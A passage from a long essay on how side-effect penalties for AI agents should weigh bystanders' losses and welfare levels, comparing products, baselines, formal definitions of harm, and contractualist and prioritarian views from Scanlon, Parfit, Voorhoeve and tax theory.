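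Eckart and colleagues reach similar exponents for chores, after dividing each person's disutility by the disutility that person would have from doing every chore. With two people and p of at least 2, minimizing the p-mean of these normalized disutilities gives an efficient division that is envy-free up to one chore. With three or more people, the division may not be envy-free up to one chore for any p smaller than the number of people.

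### A floor below every outcome

Someone who wants to keep the product can instead measure each level from a floor that no action can push it below. Reinforcement learning problems sometimes have such a floor, like the minimum value of −100 in the broken oven example. If a designer adds 101 to every value there, the student who cannot bake contributes a constant factor of 1. Adding only 100 would make that factor zero, which would make the product zero for every action, so the agent could harm the other students freely. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) notes the same effect in dividing goods, where one person with zero utility makes the Nash welfare of the whole division zero.

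The position of the floor affects the ranking:

| | Floor at 5 | Floor at 0 | Floor at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 37,125 | 60,000 | 2,880,000 |
| Action B | 47,025 | 76,000 | 3,312,000 |
| Action C | 36,000 | 64,125 | 3,251,625 |

With the floor at 5, C drops below A because Cal ends only 10 points above the floor. With the floor at −100, B's lead over C shrinks from about 19 percent to 2 percent. The further the floor is below everyone, the more the product behaves like the sum, because a one-point change then alters everyone's factor by a similar percentage.

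A designer can make the product depend on losses by placing each person's floor the same distance K below that person's baseline. Each factor is then K minus the loss. With K = 50, A scores 10 · 50 · 50 = 25,000, B scores 95,000 and C scores 91,125. An unharmed person now contributes a factor of 50 instead of zero, and a larger loss always lowers the score. But K has to exceed the largest loss any available action can cause, because the negative factors of two people below their floors would again multiply to a positive number. The choice of K can also change the ranking. If A were unavailable, the designer could set K at 20, and C would then outscore B, 3,375 to 3,200.

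*Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar shift for chores. Each person must take on exactly one unit of chores, so adding a constant to the value of every chore raises each person's utility by that constant, whichever chores they do. The paper reports that this shift adapts one mechanism from goods to chores, but that the approximate envy-freeness achieved by maximizing the Nash product for goods does not carry over.

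### The share each bystander keeps

Another way to bring in the baseline is to multiply the shares of it that people keep, w/b. Under A, for instance, Ana keeps 60 percent of her baseline and the others keep all of theirs. For three people,

(w₁/b₁) · (w₂/b₂) · (w₃/b₃) = (w₁ · w₂ · w₃) / (b₁ · b₂ · b₃)

The agent's action does not change the baselines, so the denominator is the same for every action. If the baselines are positive, dividing every product by that denominator leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds for any number of people. In the example, the denominator is 100,000, so A scores 0.6, B 0.76 and C about 0.64. The baselines cancel by division here, as they cancel by subtraction in the sum, so an agent that ranks actions by the product of retained shares doesn't need to know them.

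A designer can combine the Nash product with a task reward by taking the product's logarithm, which turns it into a sum. Each person's penalty is then ln(b/w), which is zero if they keep their whole baseline and grows as they lose more of it.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.511 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Action B | 0 | 0.274 | 0 | 0.274 |
| Action C | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.288 | 0.444 |

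Cal's loss of 5 points under C adds more to the penalty than Ben's loss of 12 under B, which is enough to rank C below B whatever happens to Ana and Ben.

Capping each share at 100 percent removes gains from the product. Action F then scores 0.70 instead of 0.77 and falls from just above B to below it. The baselines also no longer cancel, so the agent has to know them to tell who has gained.

The drawback of the product, with or without dividing by the baseline, is that a bystander close to zero can dominate the ranking. Suppose a fourth bystander, Dee, has a level of 1. Giving her one more point doubles the product, so the agent would take almost 50 points from Ana to do it, even with no task to complete. Capping the shares removes that incentive, but a loss of half a point to Dee still counts as much as a loss of 50 to Ana. If the agent misjudges an action's effect on Dee by half a point,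 that error could therefore outweigh taking nearly half of what Ana has.

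## What the loss is measured from, and whether it can be known

Losses are measured from a baseline, so any mistake in the baseline carries over into the penalty. If the designer puts Ben's baseline at 38 instead of 50, action B seems to cause him no loss, and minimax loss ranks it above C. The mistake doesn't change Ben's welfare level under any action, because welfare levels need no baseline.

### Three baselines

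Three baselines are common in work on side effects:

- Initial state: the bystander's welfare when the agent starts.
- Inaction from the start: the welfare the bystander would have now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the welfare the bystander would have if the agent did nothing on its current step, given everything it has already done. The penalty adds up the losses from all the steps.

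In Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen example, the initial state and inaction from the start give the same baseline, because the other cooks wait until the robot has finished and nothing else changes. The two baselines differ when the world would change even if the agent did nothing. The table gives the clipped loss in four cases.

| What happens | Initial state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
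|---|---|---|---|
| Ben falls from 50 to 30 through illness | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal falls from 20 to 5, which the agent could have prevented | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent raises Cal from 20 to 30, then puts him back at 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The agent takes 10 from Ben, then gives it back | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the baseline is the initial state, Ben's illness counts against the agent even if the agent had nothing to do with it. When losses are summed, an unavoidable loss of 20 doesn't affect the choice between actions, because it raises every action's score equally. Under minimax loss, only the largest loss counts, so all losses smaller than 20 are ignored. This baseline also gives the agent a reason to prevent Ben's welfare from falling, whatever the cause. That is good if the cause is illness, but the agent has the same reason to hide Ben's car keys if lending the car to a friend would lower his welfare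 to 30.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline solves this, because Ben's baseline also falls to 30. But it also gives no penalty to an agent that does damage something else was about to do. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that is deciding whether to bomb a camp. One camp nearby holds refugees, and another holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so their loss against inaction is zero, but most people would say the drone harmed them.

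The inaction baseline also does not penalize an agent for failing to help. If Cal's welfare will fall to 5 unless the agent shuts off a tap, his baseline is 5, so leaving the tap running counts as no loss. The initial-state baseline does give the agent a reason to rescue him, but only because it treats every decline alike, including the one that follows from lending a car. None of the three baselines counts a missed chance to raise Cal above 20.

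The meaning of "doing nothing" is not always clear. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. If the car had carried on, the crash would have injured him much more severely, so he has gained against that baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead defines the baseline as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and gives the environment separate transition probabilities for that case. For Bob, that presumably means driving himself. The distinction also matters for slower machines, because a deployed robot that stands idle in a doorway still blocks it.

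A stepwise inaction baseline penalizes an agent for undoing its own good effects. Suppose the agent clears snow from Cal's path to get past, which raises his welfare from 20 to 30, and later finds that the quickest place to dump more snow is on the same path. If the baseline is inaction from the start, dumping it there incurs no penalty, since Cal would have been at 20 anyway. If the penalty also counted gains as departures from that baseline, the agent would bury the path even when that took extra work, because doing so would remove the penalty for Cal's gain. Stepwise inaction compares dumping the snow with leaving the path clear, so the loss is 10.

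This works only if the penalty clips each step separately. Suppose nothing changes without the agent, and write s₀, s₁, …, s_T for the states it passes through. The unclipped loss on one step is V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}), and the sum over all steps is

(V(s₀) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₁) − V(s₂)) + … + (V(s_{T−1}) − V(s_T)) = V(s₀) − V(s_T)

This is the loss from the initial state, which puts no penalty on dumping the snow. Clipping each step stops Cal's earlier gain from cancelling his later loss, but it also stops a repair from cancelling earlier damage. In the craft world, an agent that picks up the only key incurs the loss at once and recovers nothing by returning the key, so it would leave with the key if returning it took even one extra step.

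### Harm relative to a default

In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which the three have since expanded, the measure of harm depends both on a baseline and on what else the agent could have done. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) for the person affected, and there is a default utility d, below which an outcome can count as harmful. Suppose the agent's action, rather than some alternative, caused outcome o rather than o′. The harm relative to that alternative is

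max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm of the action is the largest such number over all the alternatives that pass a causal test, or zero if none does. The test is based on whether the outcome would have been different under the alternative, but we can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody, because the bomb came first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees survive, so the bomb caused their deaths and harmed them.

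In the main example, Alice tips a waiter after a $100 meal. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2 because a 20 percent tip is customary. If Alice has only $5 in cash and cannot get more, giving all of it does no harm, because she had no better alternative. A plain loss from the default would be 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If she gives only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although maximizing the waiter's utility would take all $30.

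In a second example, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximizing total welfare favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, so they conclude that taking the organs harms Billy and that leaving him alone harms nobody.

That conclusion depends on what the default is. If it is the patients' current state, ill but alive, then letting them die leaves them below it. Since the hospital could have saved them, the formula gives five harms, which together could outweigh the harm to Billy. Leaving Billy alone is harmless only if each patient's default is the death that will follow without a transplant. The example therefore needs inaction, rather than the initial state, as its baseline.

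### No treatment as the default

In medical cases, however, Beckers and colleagues reject inaction as the default. They criticize another quantitative definition of harm, by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, which compares each action with a default action such as not treating the patient. The two groups disagree about a case in which a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent recovery rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

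| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens's group asks whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would, while half of the 20 percent killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated. Beckers's group takes recovery as the default and also compares the treatments with each other. Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of the 20 percent who die after treatment 1, or 16 percent of all patients. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, because it kills before the disease can.

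Beckers's group objects that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so minimizing harm alone would favour treating nobody over treatment 2. This is a serious objection to an agent that only minimizes harm, but by the group's own account, Richens and colleagues propose maximizing U − λh, where U is expected utility, h is expected harm, and λ is the weight given to harm. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is.

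Comparing every alternative also makes an action's harm depend, oddly, on which other actions are available. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients only because treatment 2 exists. If the hospital stopped offering treatment 2, the harm would drop to zero, because everyone who died after treatment 1 would also have died untreated. Similarly, an agent that gains new abilities can cause more harm with an action it has always taken, because it could now have done something better. The default limits this effect, since an alternative counts only up to d.

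### How a default can bring levels back

Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default, and regard this as a strength of their account. On their view, a dispute over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising them is a dispute about the right default, and so is one between a family and a hospital over a tumour that an automated system missed. Defaults can also change over time. Medication that keeps a patient stable but not fully healthy causes harm if the default is full health and surgery would probably have restored it. But if the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is now life on it, the medication causes no harm, while surgery with a small risk of death does.

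This freedom means that a measure of losses can again depend on welfare levels. The table sums the formula's results for the three bystanders, first with a default of 50 for everyone and then with each person's own baseline as the default. The middle column uses the common default but adds action F to the agent's options, which takes 30 points from Ana to give Cal 2.

| | Common default of 50 | Common default of 50, F available | Own baselines, F available |
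|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Action A | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Action B | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Action C | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Action F | – | 0 | 30 |

With the common default, action A causes no harm, because Ana ends at 60. Action B takes Ben 12 points below the default. Under C, Ben's and Cal's 5-point losses count, but Ana's does not. The default works like a poverty line, so the agent can again take from Ana without penalty as long as she stays above it.

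When F is available, the common default also gives the agent maximin's incentive to harm Ana. Doing nothing then leaves Cal 2 points below what he could have had, and all of that shortfall counts as harm because it lies below 50. F scores zero, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. If the default is each person's own baseline, Ana's loss counts in full and Cal's missed gain doesn't count.

Beckers and colleagues also see a problem with simply adding up harms. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 by one unit each. They think we would judge it quite differently if all 1,000 came from one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, than if they were picked at random. They therefore start with a list of groups chosen in advance, where a group can be a single person. If the average harm in at least one of these groups exceeds the population average by more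 than β, they add a fixed penalty α to the total.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each count as a group, the defaults are their own baselines, α is 20 and β is 5. Under B, Ben's harm of 12 is 8 above the average of 4, which exceeds β, so B's score rises by α, from 12 to 32. A's score rises from 40 to 60. C harms everyone equally, so its score stays at 15 and it now ranks first. If β is 10, B avoids the penalty and ranks first again.

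The penalty depends on a comparison with the average, so an agent can avoid it by harming more people. Suppose C is unavailable, and the agent can carry out B in a way that also takes 8 points each from Ana and Cal. The total harm is then 28 and the average is about 9.3, so Ben's harm is less than 5 above the average. Since 28 is lower than 32, the agent would harm two extra people to bring the average closer to Ben's harm.

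### What trials leave out

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline, there may be no way to measure the losses. Suppose half of the bystanders would do well if the agent acted, and half would do well if it did not. If these are the same people, acting harms nobody, but if they are entirely different people, acting harms one half and helps the other. A randomized trial would give the same result in both cases, because each person is observed in only one condition.

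The average levels need only the distribution of outcomes under each action, which a trial can estimate. Individual losses need the joint distribution, meaning how the two outcomes pair up within each person. If a share p of people would do well without the agent and a share q do well with it, the trial tells us only that

max(0, p − q) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

When p and q are both one half, the range is 0 to 50 percent. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes as widely used in research on this kind of harm. The estimates for the two treatments above depend on the same missing information, and they assume that the effects of treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment are independent. Without that assumption, the 10 percent that Richens's group gives for treatment 2 and the 16 percent that Beckers's group gives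 for treatment 1 could each be anything from 0 to 20 percent.

The problem arises only for clipped losses. The average unclipped loss is the average baseline minus the average level, and a trial can estimate both. If doing well is worth 100 points and doing badly 0, the average unclipped loss in the example is 50 − 50 = 0. The average clipped loss could be anywhere from 0 to 50, and the largest individual loss is either 0 or 100. This makes minimax loss harder to use than the sum.

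Knowing more about people can narrow the range. Suppose half the bystanders live upstairs, where 90 percent do well without the agent and 10 percent do well with it, and the other half live downstairs, where the figures are reversed. The formula gives 80 to 90 percent harmed upstairs and 0 to 10 percent downstairs, so the overall range is 40 to 50 percent. Researchers also narrow the range by assuming that people who do better under one action tend to do better under the other, perhaps because they are healthier to begin with. The strongest form of this assumption reduces the share harmed in the original example to zero, but Sawant and Stensrud point out that no experiment can test the assumption.

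A designer can avoid the problem by using the initial state as the baseline, because the agent can record Ben's welfare before and after it acts. This baseline is the easiest to know, but under it the agent is penalized for Ben's illness. A deterministic simulation also solves the problem, since the designer can run it with and without the agent. But a standard reinforcement learning model of a world that involves chance gives only the probability of each next state under each action, and those probabilities are compatible with many ways of pairing the outcomes of one action with those of another.

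If an AI system makes its own assumption about the pairing, an observer may be unable to identify that assumption. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer how much harm a system's decisions cause according to its internal model.

### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that counting the people an action harms would be a poor guide even with full information. They construct an example with three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

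| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment if it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. Strong antibiotics help between half and two thirds of patients compared with no treatment, so the doctors switch. Weak antibiotics help between half and two thirds compared with strong ones, so the doctors switch again. But weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so under the same rule the doctors would switch back to no treatment.

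Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. This cannot produce a circular ranking and needs only the distributions that a trial reveals, but the result depends heavily on the utilities. If they equal the ranks, all three options score 3.5. Two other scales in the paper also respect the ranking of outcomes, but one puts strong antibiotics first, weak ones second and no treatment last, while the other reverses that order.

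Defenders of individual losses can reply that the circle comes from two features of the rule that they don't need. The rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, as Sawant and Stensrud themselves point out. It also changes the comparator, from no treatment in the first trial to strong antibiotics in the second. Suppose we instead measure every clipped loss from no treatment, using the ranks as utilities. With strong antibiotics, between a third and a half of patients lose 2 points, for an average loss of 0.67 to 1. With weak antibiotics, between two thirds and five sixths lose 1 point, for an average loss of 0.67 to 0.83. For any given joint distribution, each option has a single average loss, so the ranking cannot go in a circle.

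The reply restores consistency, but the two ranges overlap, so trials may still not show which antibiotic causes the smaller loss. It also assigns a loss of zero to not treating, which is what Beckers's group objected to. Weighing harm against expected utility again helps. Strong antibiotics score 6 before any deduction for harm on the scale that favours them, and not treating scores about 4.2. Their average loss is at most 1, so they still score higher as long as λ is below about 1.8.

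Fixing the comparator may be difficult in practice, because doctors usually compare a new treatment with the current one. Stepwise inaction has the same moving comparator. An agent that used it, and accepted any step that helped at least as many people as it harmed, could go through the same cycle.

### Losses from the best possible outcome

Another option is to measure losses from the best outcome the agent could have achieved. Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on many people's choices between pairs of responses. The paper defines the welfare loss from this training as the weighted total welfare under the best possible model minus the total under the trained one.

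Either regret or harm can occur without the other. Suppose the agent can either do nothing, for a total welfare of 170, or take action G, which leaves Ana at 90, Ben at 50 and Cal at 60, for a total of 200. If inaction is the baseline, doing nothing harms nobody but has a regret of 30. G has no regret, but it leaves Ana 10 points below her baseline.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find the second pattern in data on how 2,387 people judged responses from language models. They measure each person's welfare from a different baseline, a model that chooses at random between the two responses. Even under the model with the highest total welfare, which has zero regret by definition, some people were worse off than under random choice. Setting a floor on everyone's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare. They assume that a fixed set of features captures what people want from a response, so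 their analysis may miss harms outside those features.

As a side-effect penalty, total regret ranks actions the same way as the sum of welfare levels, because the best total is the same whichever action the agent takes. Individual shortfalls from the optimum can rank them differently, but in a way that is hard to defend. Ana would be at 90 under G, the optimum, so doing nothing counts as a gain of 10 for her and a loss of 40 for Cal. Minimax loss with this baseline selects G and doesn't count Ana's loss of 10, because the baseline already includes it.

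Marklund and colleagues object to using the optimum as a reference point because an agent can fall short of it and still do good. They use the value without the agent as a baseline, which separates beneficial results from detrimental ones. To judge how bad a detrimental result is, they add a second reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline, while one that undoes most of what people have built comes close to the second point. Both reference values are averages for a single designer's preferences, so the designer can estimate them without knowing how outcomes pair up. With several bystanders, though, such an average would let Cal's gain offset Ana's loss.

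## Whether a complaint depends on the loss, the level or both

Once a designer has fixed the baseline, everyone can agree that action B takes 12 points from Ben and action C takes 5 from Cal. They can still disagree about whose complaint is stronger, because Cal loses less than Ben but also starts with less. Philosophers have measured the strength of a complaint by the burden on the person, by how badly off the person ends up, and by both together.

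Much of this debate concerns contractualism, the theory in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The dispute is over what makes a rejection reasonable.

### The burden on each person

The simplest contractualist case for counting losses runs as follows.

1. An action must be justifiable to each person it affects.
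2. Only individuals can object to it. Nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses, so the sum is nobody's objection.
3. An objection is stronger the larger the burden on the person who makes it.
4. The agent should therefore choose the action whose strongest objection is weakest.

If we measure burdens from the baseline, this is minimax loss, and it selects C, under which nobody loses more than 5 points.

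An example of Scanlon's, which Parfit retells in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, supports the second premise. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that very many people are enjoying. If enough people are watching, adding up their pleasure favours leaving Jones in pain. But no single viewer would lose anything close to what Jones suffers.

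Scanlon does not hold the third premise in this simple form. Parfit quotes a passage from Scanlon's 1998 book in which a person in greater pain has a stronger claim to relief, even if someone else could get more relief. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon says he is inclined to agree that a reason to help someone may vary with how badly off that person would otherwise be. The pure burden view is a useful simplification, but Scanlon is closer to the view that both the burden and the level matter.

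The pure view also looks very demanding. Parfit attributes to Scanlon a "Greater Burden Claim": you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden others much more. In one of Parfit's cases, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Under this claim, Grey seems required to give the organ, though most people would call the gift admirable but optional. White's burden here is the gap between his life without the organ and the life he could have had with it. If the baseline is instead what happens when nobody acts, White loses nothing when Grey keeps the organ.

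### How badly off people end up

Parfit thinks the burden view often gives the right answer for the wrong reason. He describes two cases in which doctors must choose whom to treat. In Case One, Jack will die at 30 without treatment, and the others at 70. The doctors can either give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others 5 more. Parfit finds it fairly plausible to choose Jack over even twenty or more of the others.

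In Case Two, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can let Jack live to 70, or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack would still gain far more than anyone else, so the burden view still favours giving him the 40 years, even against a million others. Parfit calls this clearly false. He thinks giving everyone 5 more years would be better even if there were only six or seven others, or perhaps fewer. The individual benefits are the same size in both cases, so the difference must come from how badly off the others are. He recommends the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger claims the worse off they are.

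He also thinks Scanlon should let people's benefits add up. One way to meet both demands is to add up a concave function of each person's lifespan. The table shows how many people must gain 5 years to balance Jack's gain of 40 years under four such sums.

| | Years | Square root of years | Logarithm of years | Minus 1/years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case One: others who live to 75 instead of 70 | 8 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 20 |
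| Case Two: people, including Jack, who live to 35 instead of 30 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4 |

More strongly concave functions give Jack more protection in Case One and less in Case Two, as Parfit's judgements require. Maximin also favours treating Jack in Case One and everyone in Case Two, but in Case One it favours treating Jack no matter how many others there are, which Parfit considers too extreme.

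Both of Parfit's cases concern who should receive help. Nobody ends up worse off than if the doctors did nothing, so a penalty on losses relative to inaction would be zero for every option. The cases therefore count strongly against measuring a person's claim to help only by how much they would benefit, but less directly against penalizing an agent for taking something away.

Larry Temkin, in his 1993 book *Inequality*, instead measures a complaint by how far someone falls short of other people. One version compares everyone with the best-off person. At the baseline, Ben is 50 points behind Ana and Cal is 80 behind, for a total of 130. Action A reduces the total to 50 by bringing Ana down to 60, so it ranks above B, C and doing nothing, although it helps nobody. Critics call this the levelling-down objection. Temkin accepts that equality is one value among several, so he need not recommend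 A overall. But an agent penalized only for complaints about inequality would have a reason to harm Ana.

### Complaints that combine the two

Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, examines a combined view known as the Complaint Model. On this view, a person's complaint grows as their level falls and as they lose more compared with the best outcome available to them. He gives each level w a moral value g(w), where g is an increasing, concave function, and defines a person's complaint as

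g(level in their best available outcome) − g(level in this outcome)

The model then chooses the option against which the largest complaint is smallest.

Suppose a council can either improve a park or remove a wall that blocks a homeowner's view. The homeowner's welfare would be 79 without the wall and 49 with it. A dog walker's welfare would be 52 with the better park and 48 without it. With g as the square root, the homeowner's complaint against improving the park is 1.9 and the dog walker's complaint against removing the wall is 0.3, so under the model the council would remove the wall. Under leximin it would improve the park, because the lowest level would be 49 instead of 48. If the dog walker's levels were 4 and 0, he would still stand to lose 4 points, but his complaint would rise to 2.0 and the council would improve the park under the model too.

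The next table applies each view to the three bystanders. Under A, B and C, each person's best available outcome is the same as their baseline, so using either as the reference point gives the same result. Lower scores are better, except in the second row.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 40 | 12 | 5 | C |
| Lowest level | 20 | 20 | 15 | A and B |
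| Total shortfall from the best-off person | 50 | 142 | 130 | A |
| Largest loss of square-root value | 2.25 | 0.91 | 0.60 | C |
| Total loss of square-root value | 2.25 | 0.91 | 1.22 | B |

The fourth row is the Complaint Model. If g were the logarithm, B would come first in that row too, because Ben's complaint against B (0.27) would be smaller than Cal's against C (0.29).

Measuring complaints from the best available outcome can, awkwardly, make the choice between two options depend on whether a third, worse option is available. If A, the worst option, becomes unavailable, Ben's best outcome is 45, under C, so his complaint against B shrinks from 0.91 to 0.54. Cal's complaint against C is still 0.60, so the model switches from C to B.

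Comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle. Voorhoeve discusses an example by the economist Bertil Tungodden in which the model ranks the second distribution above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third. Voorhoeve replies that the first distribution involves different losses depending on which distribution it is compared with, so it isn't really the same alternative in both comparisons. He grants that this makes the model inconvenient for choices among three or more options. A fixed baseline avoids the problem, as it does for the three tuberculosis treatments.

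### A queue on an island

Voorhoeve's main objection to the Complaint Model is a case about waiting for treatment. A disease strikes 900 people spread around the coast of an island, and each patient loses the same amount of moral value with each day's delay. A vehicle carrying the medicine can take one of two roads. On Alpha, it treats person 1 on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on up to person 900 on day 900. On Omega, it treats person 900 on day 2, person 1 on day 3, and so on up to person 899 on day 901.

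Person 900 waits 898 days longer under Alpha than under Omega, while everyone else waits 2 days longer under Omega. Omega is therefore the right choice under the Complaint Model. But every place in the queue is served a day later under Omega. Whoever is first waits 2 days instead of 1, and whoever is last waits 901 instead of 900. Voorhoeve concludes that the model makes every position worse for the sake of one person's complaint.

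He considers adding up the complaints instead, which favours Alpha. But the best-outcome values cancel, as baselines do in any unclipped sum, so minimizing the sum of complaints is the same as maximizing the sum of g(w). This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the losses.

In a variant, the vehicle can take a third road, Psi, on which it treats person 900 on day 1 and everyone else one day later than on Alpha. Waiting times then range from 1 to 900 days on both Alpha and Psi, and only the order of the people differs. Person 900 would lose 899 days if the vehicle took Alpha rather than Psi, and the others would lose 899 days in total if it took Psi rather than Alpha. Voorhoeve reports that people he discussed this with were divided. He tentatively thinks the two roads are equally good, since nobody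 has a claim to a particular place in the queue.

His argument assumes that no queue has formed and that neither road is the status quo, but a side-effect penalty does not assume this. If the vehicle is already on Alpha, staying there causes no losses, so a penalty on clipped losses gives the agent no reason to switch to Psi or Omega. If it is already on Omega, the same penalty favours staying there, because switching would make person 900 wait 898 days, even though every place in the queue would improve. The objection therefore still applies to a baseline that has no moral claim to respect.

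In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, Otsuka agrees with Scanlon, against Parfit, that it matters whether a person is worse off than they could have been, but he denies that justifying a principle to each particular person is all that matters.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a more cautious way to add claims together. He starts from two common judgements: we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, his principle treats a claim as stronger the more the person would gain and the lower the level they would start from. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the agent should satisfy the greatest sum of claims that count.

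This principle corrects a fault in minimax loss, which would take 5 points from each of a thousand people to avoid taking 6 from one. If everyone starts at the same level, a loss of 5 is close enough to 6 to count, and the thousand people's combined claims outweigh the one person's. If they would each lose only a hundredth of a point, their claims don't count, even though their losses add up to 10 points. The principle does not specify how close the losses must be, so a designer would have to choose a threshold.

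Matthew Adler's 2012 book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* also starts from individual claims that depend on both a person's level of well-being and the change in it. But it arrives at a sum of a concave function of each person's well-being, with no threshold.

### Equal sacrifice and least sacrifice

Economists faced a similar choice when they asked how to share the tax burden. John Stuart Mill argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that equality in taxation means equality of sacrifice. In an 1897 paper, Francis Edgeworth proposed minimizing the total sacrifice instead. Both measured sacrifice as the utility a person loses by paying the tax.

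Suppose the three bystanders have incomes of 100, 50 and 20, and the state needs to raise 30 from them. How much each should pay under Mill's principle depends on how quickly money becomes less useful as people get richer.

| | Ana pays | Ben pays | Cal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice, utility = income | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal sacrifice, utility = logarithm of income | 17.6 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
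| Equal sacrifice, utility = −1/income | 22.5 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Least total sacrifice, any of the concave utilities | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, equal sacrifice means everyone pays the same share of their income. Edgeworth's rule takes the whole tax from Ana, since the last pound matters least to the richest person. If the state needed more than 50, it would start taxing Ben only once Ana's income had fallen to his. Edgeworth doubted that a government should go this far, partly because high taxes can reduce what people produce.

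Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that pre-tax income has no moral standing as a baseline, because nobody could earn it without the laws, courts and public services that taxes pay for. Asking how much a tax takes from what people "had" therefore assumes the income was already theirs, when it existed only because of a system that includes the tax. They think we should judge the whole system of property and taxation by how people fare under it.

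This objection damages Mill's principle of equal sacrifice but barely affects Edgeworth's principle of least total sacrifice. Edgeworth's rule is stated in terms of losses, but total sacrifice is an unclipped sum, so the baselines cancel and the rule depends only on incomes after tax. Equal sacrifice needs the baseline because it compares what each person loses. Minimax loss and the clipped sum need it too, so anyone who uses them has to explain why the baseline deserves respect.

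### Holdings an agent has no authority to change

A designer can reply that Murphy and Nagel address people who set the rules of property and taxation, and that a delivery robot or a scheduling assistant has no such authority. Even if nobody can justify Ana having so much more than Cal, it doesn't follow that a robot on an errand may correct the difference by moving her ramp. On this reply, the baseline limits what the agent may do and implies nothing about whether the distribution is fair.

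Scanlon's answer to the case of Grey and White gives some support to this reply, although he is writing about people. He argues that we should compare the general effects of living under different principles, as well as the gains and losses from one act. People have strong reason to want security, including being able to count on keeping what they have. If anyone who would benefit more could demand an organ, White could keep Grey's only until someone with a stronger need came along. The right to demand organs would therefore be worth less even to those who need one. Scanlon concedes that his conclusion may be disputed.

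The same reasoning applies to the ramp. If agents may move it whenever somebody would benefit more, Cal can't rely on it either. A penalty that scores only one action at a time leaves out this loss of security, because it comes from the policy. But the argument is weaker if the same people nearly always lose. If Ana is permanently well off and Cal permanently badly off, Cal mostly gains at Ana's expense and may reasonably prefer a less secure arrangement.

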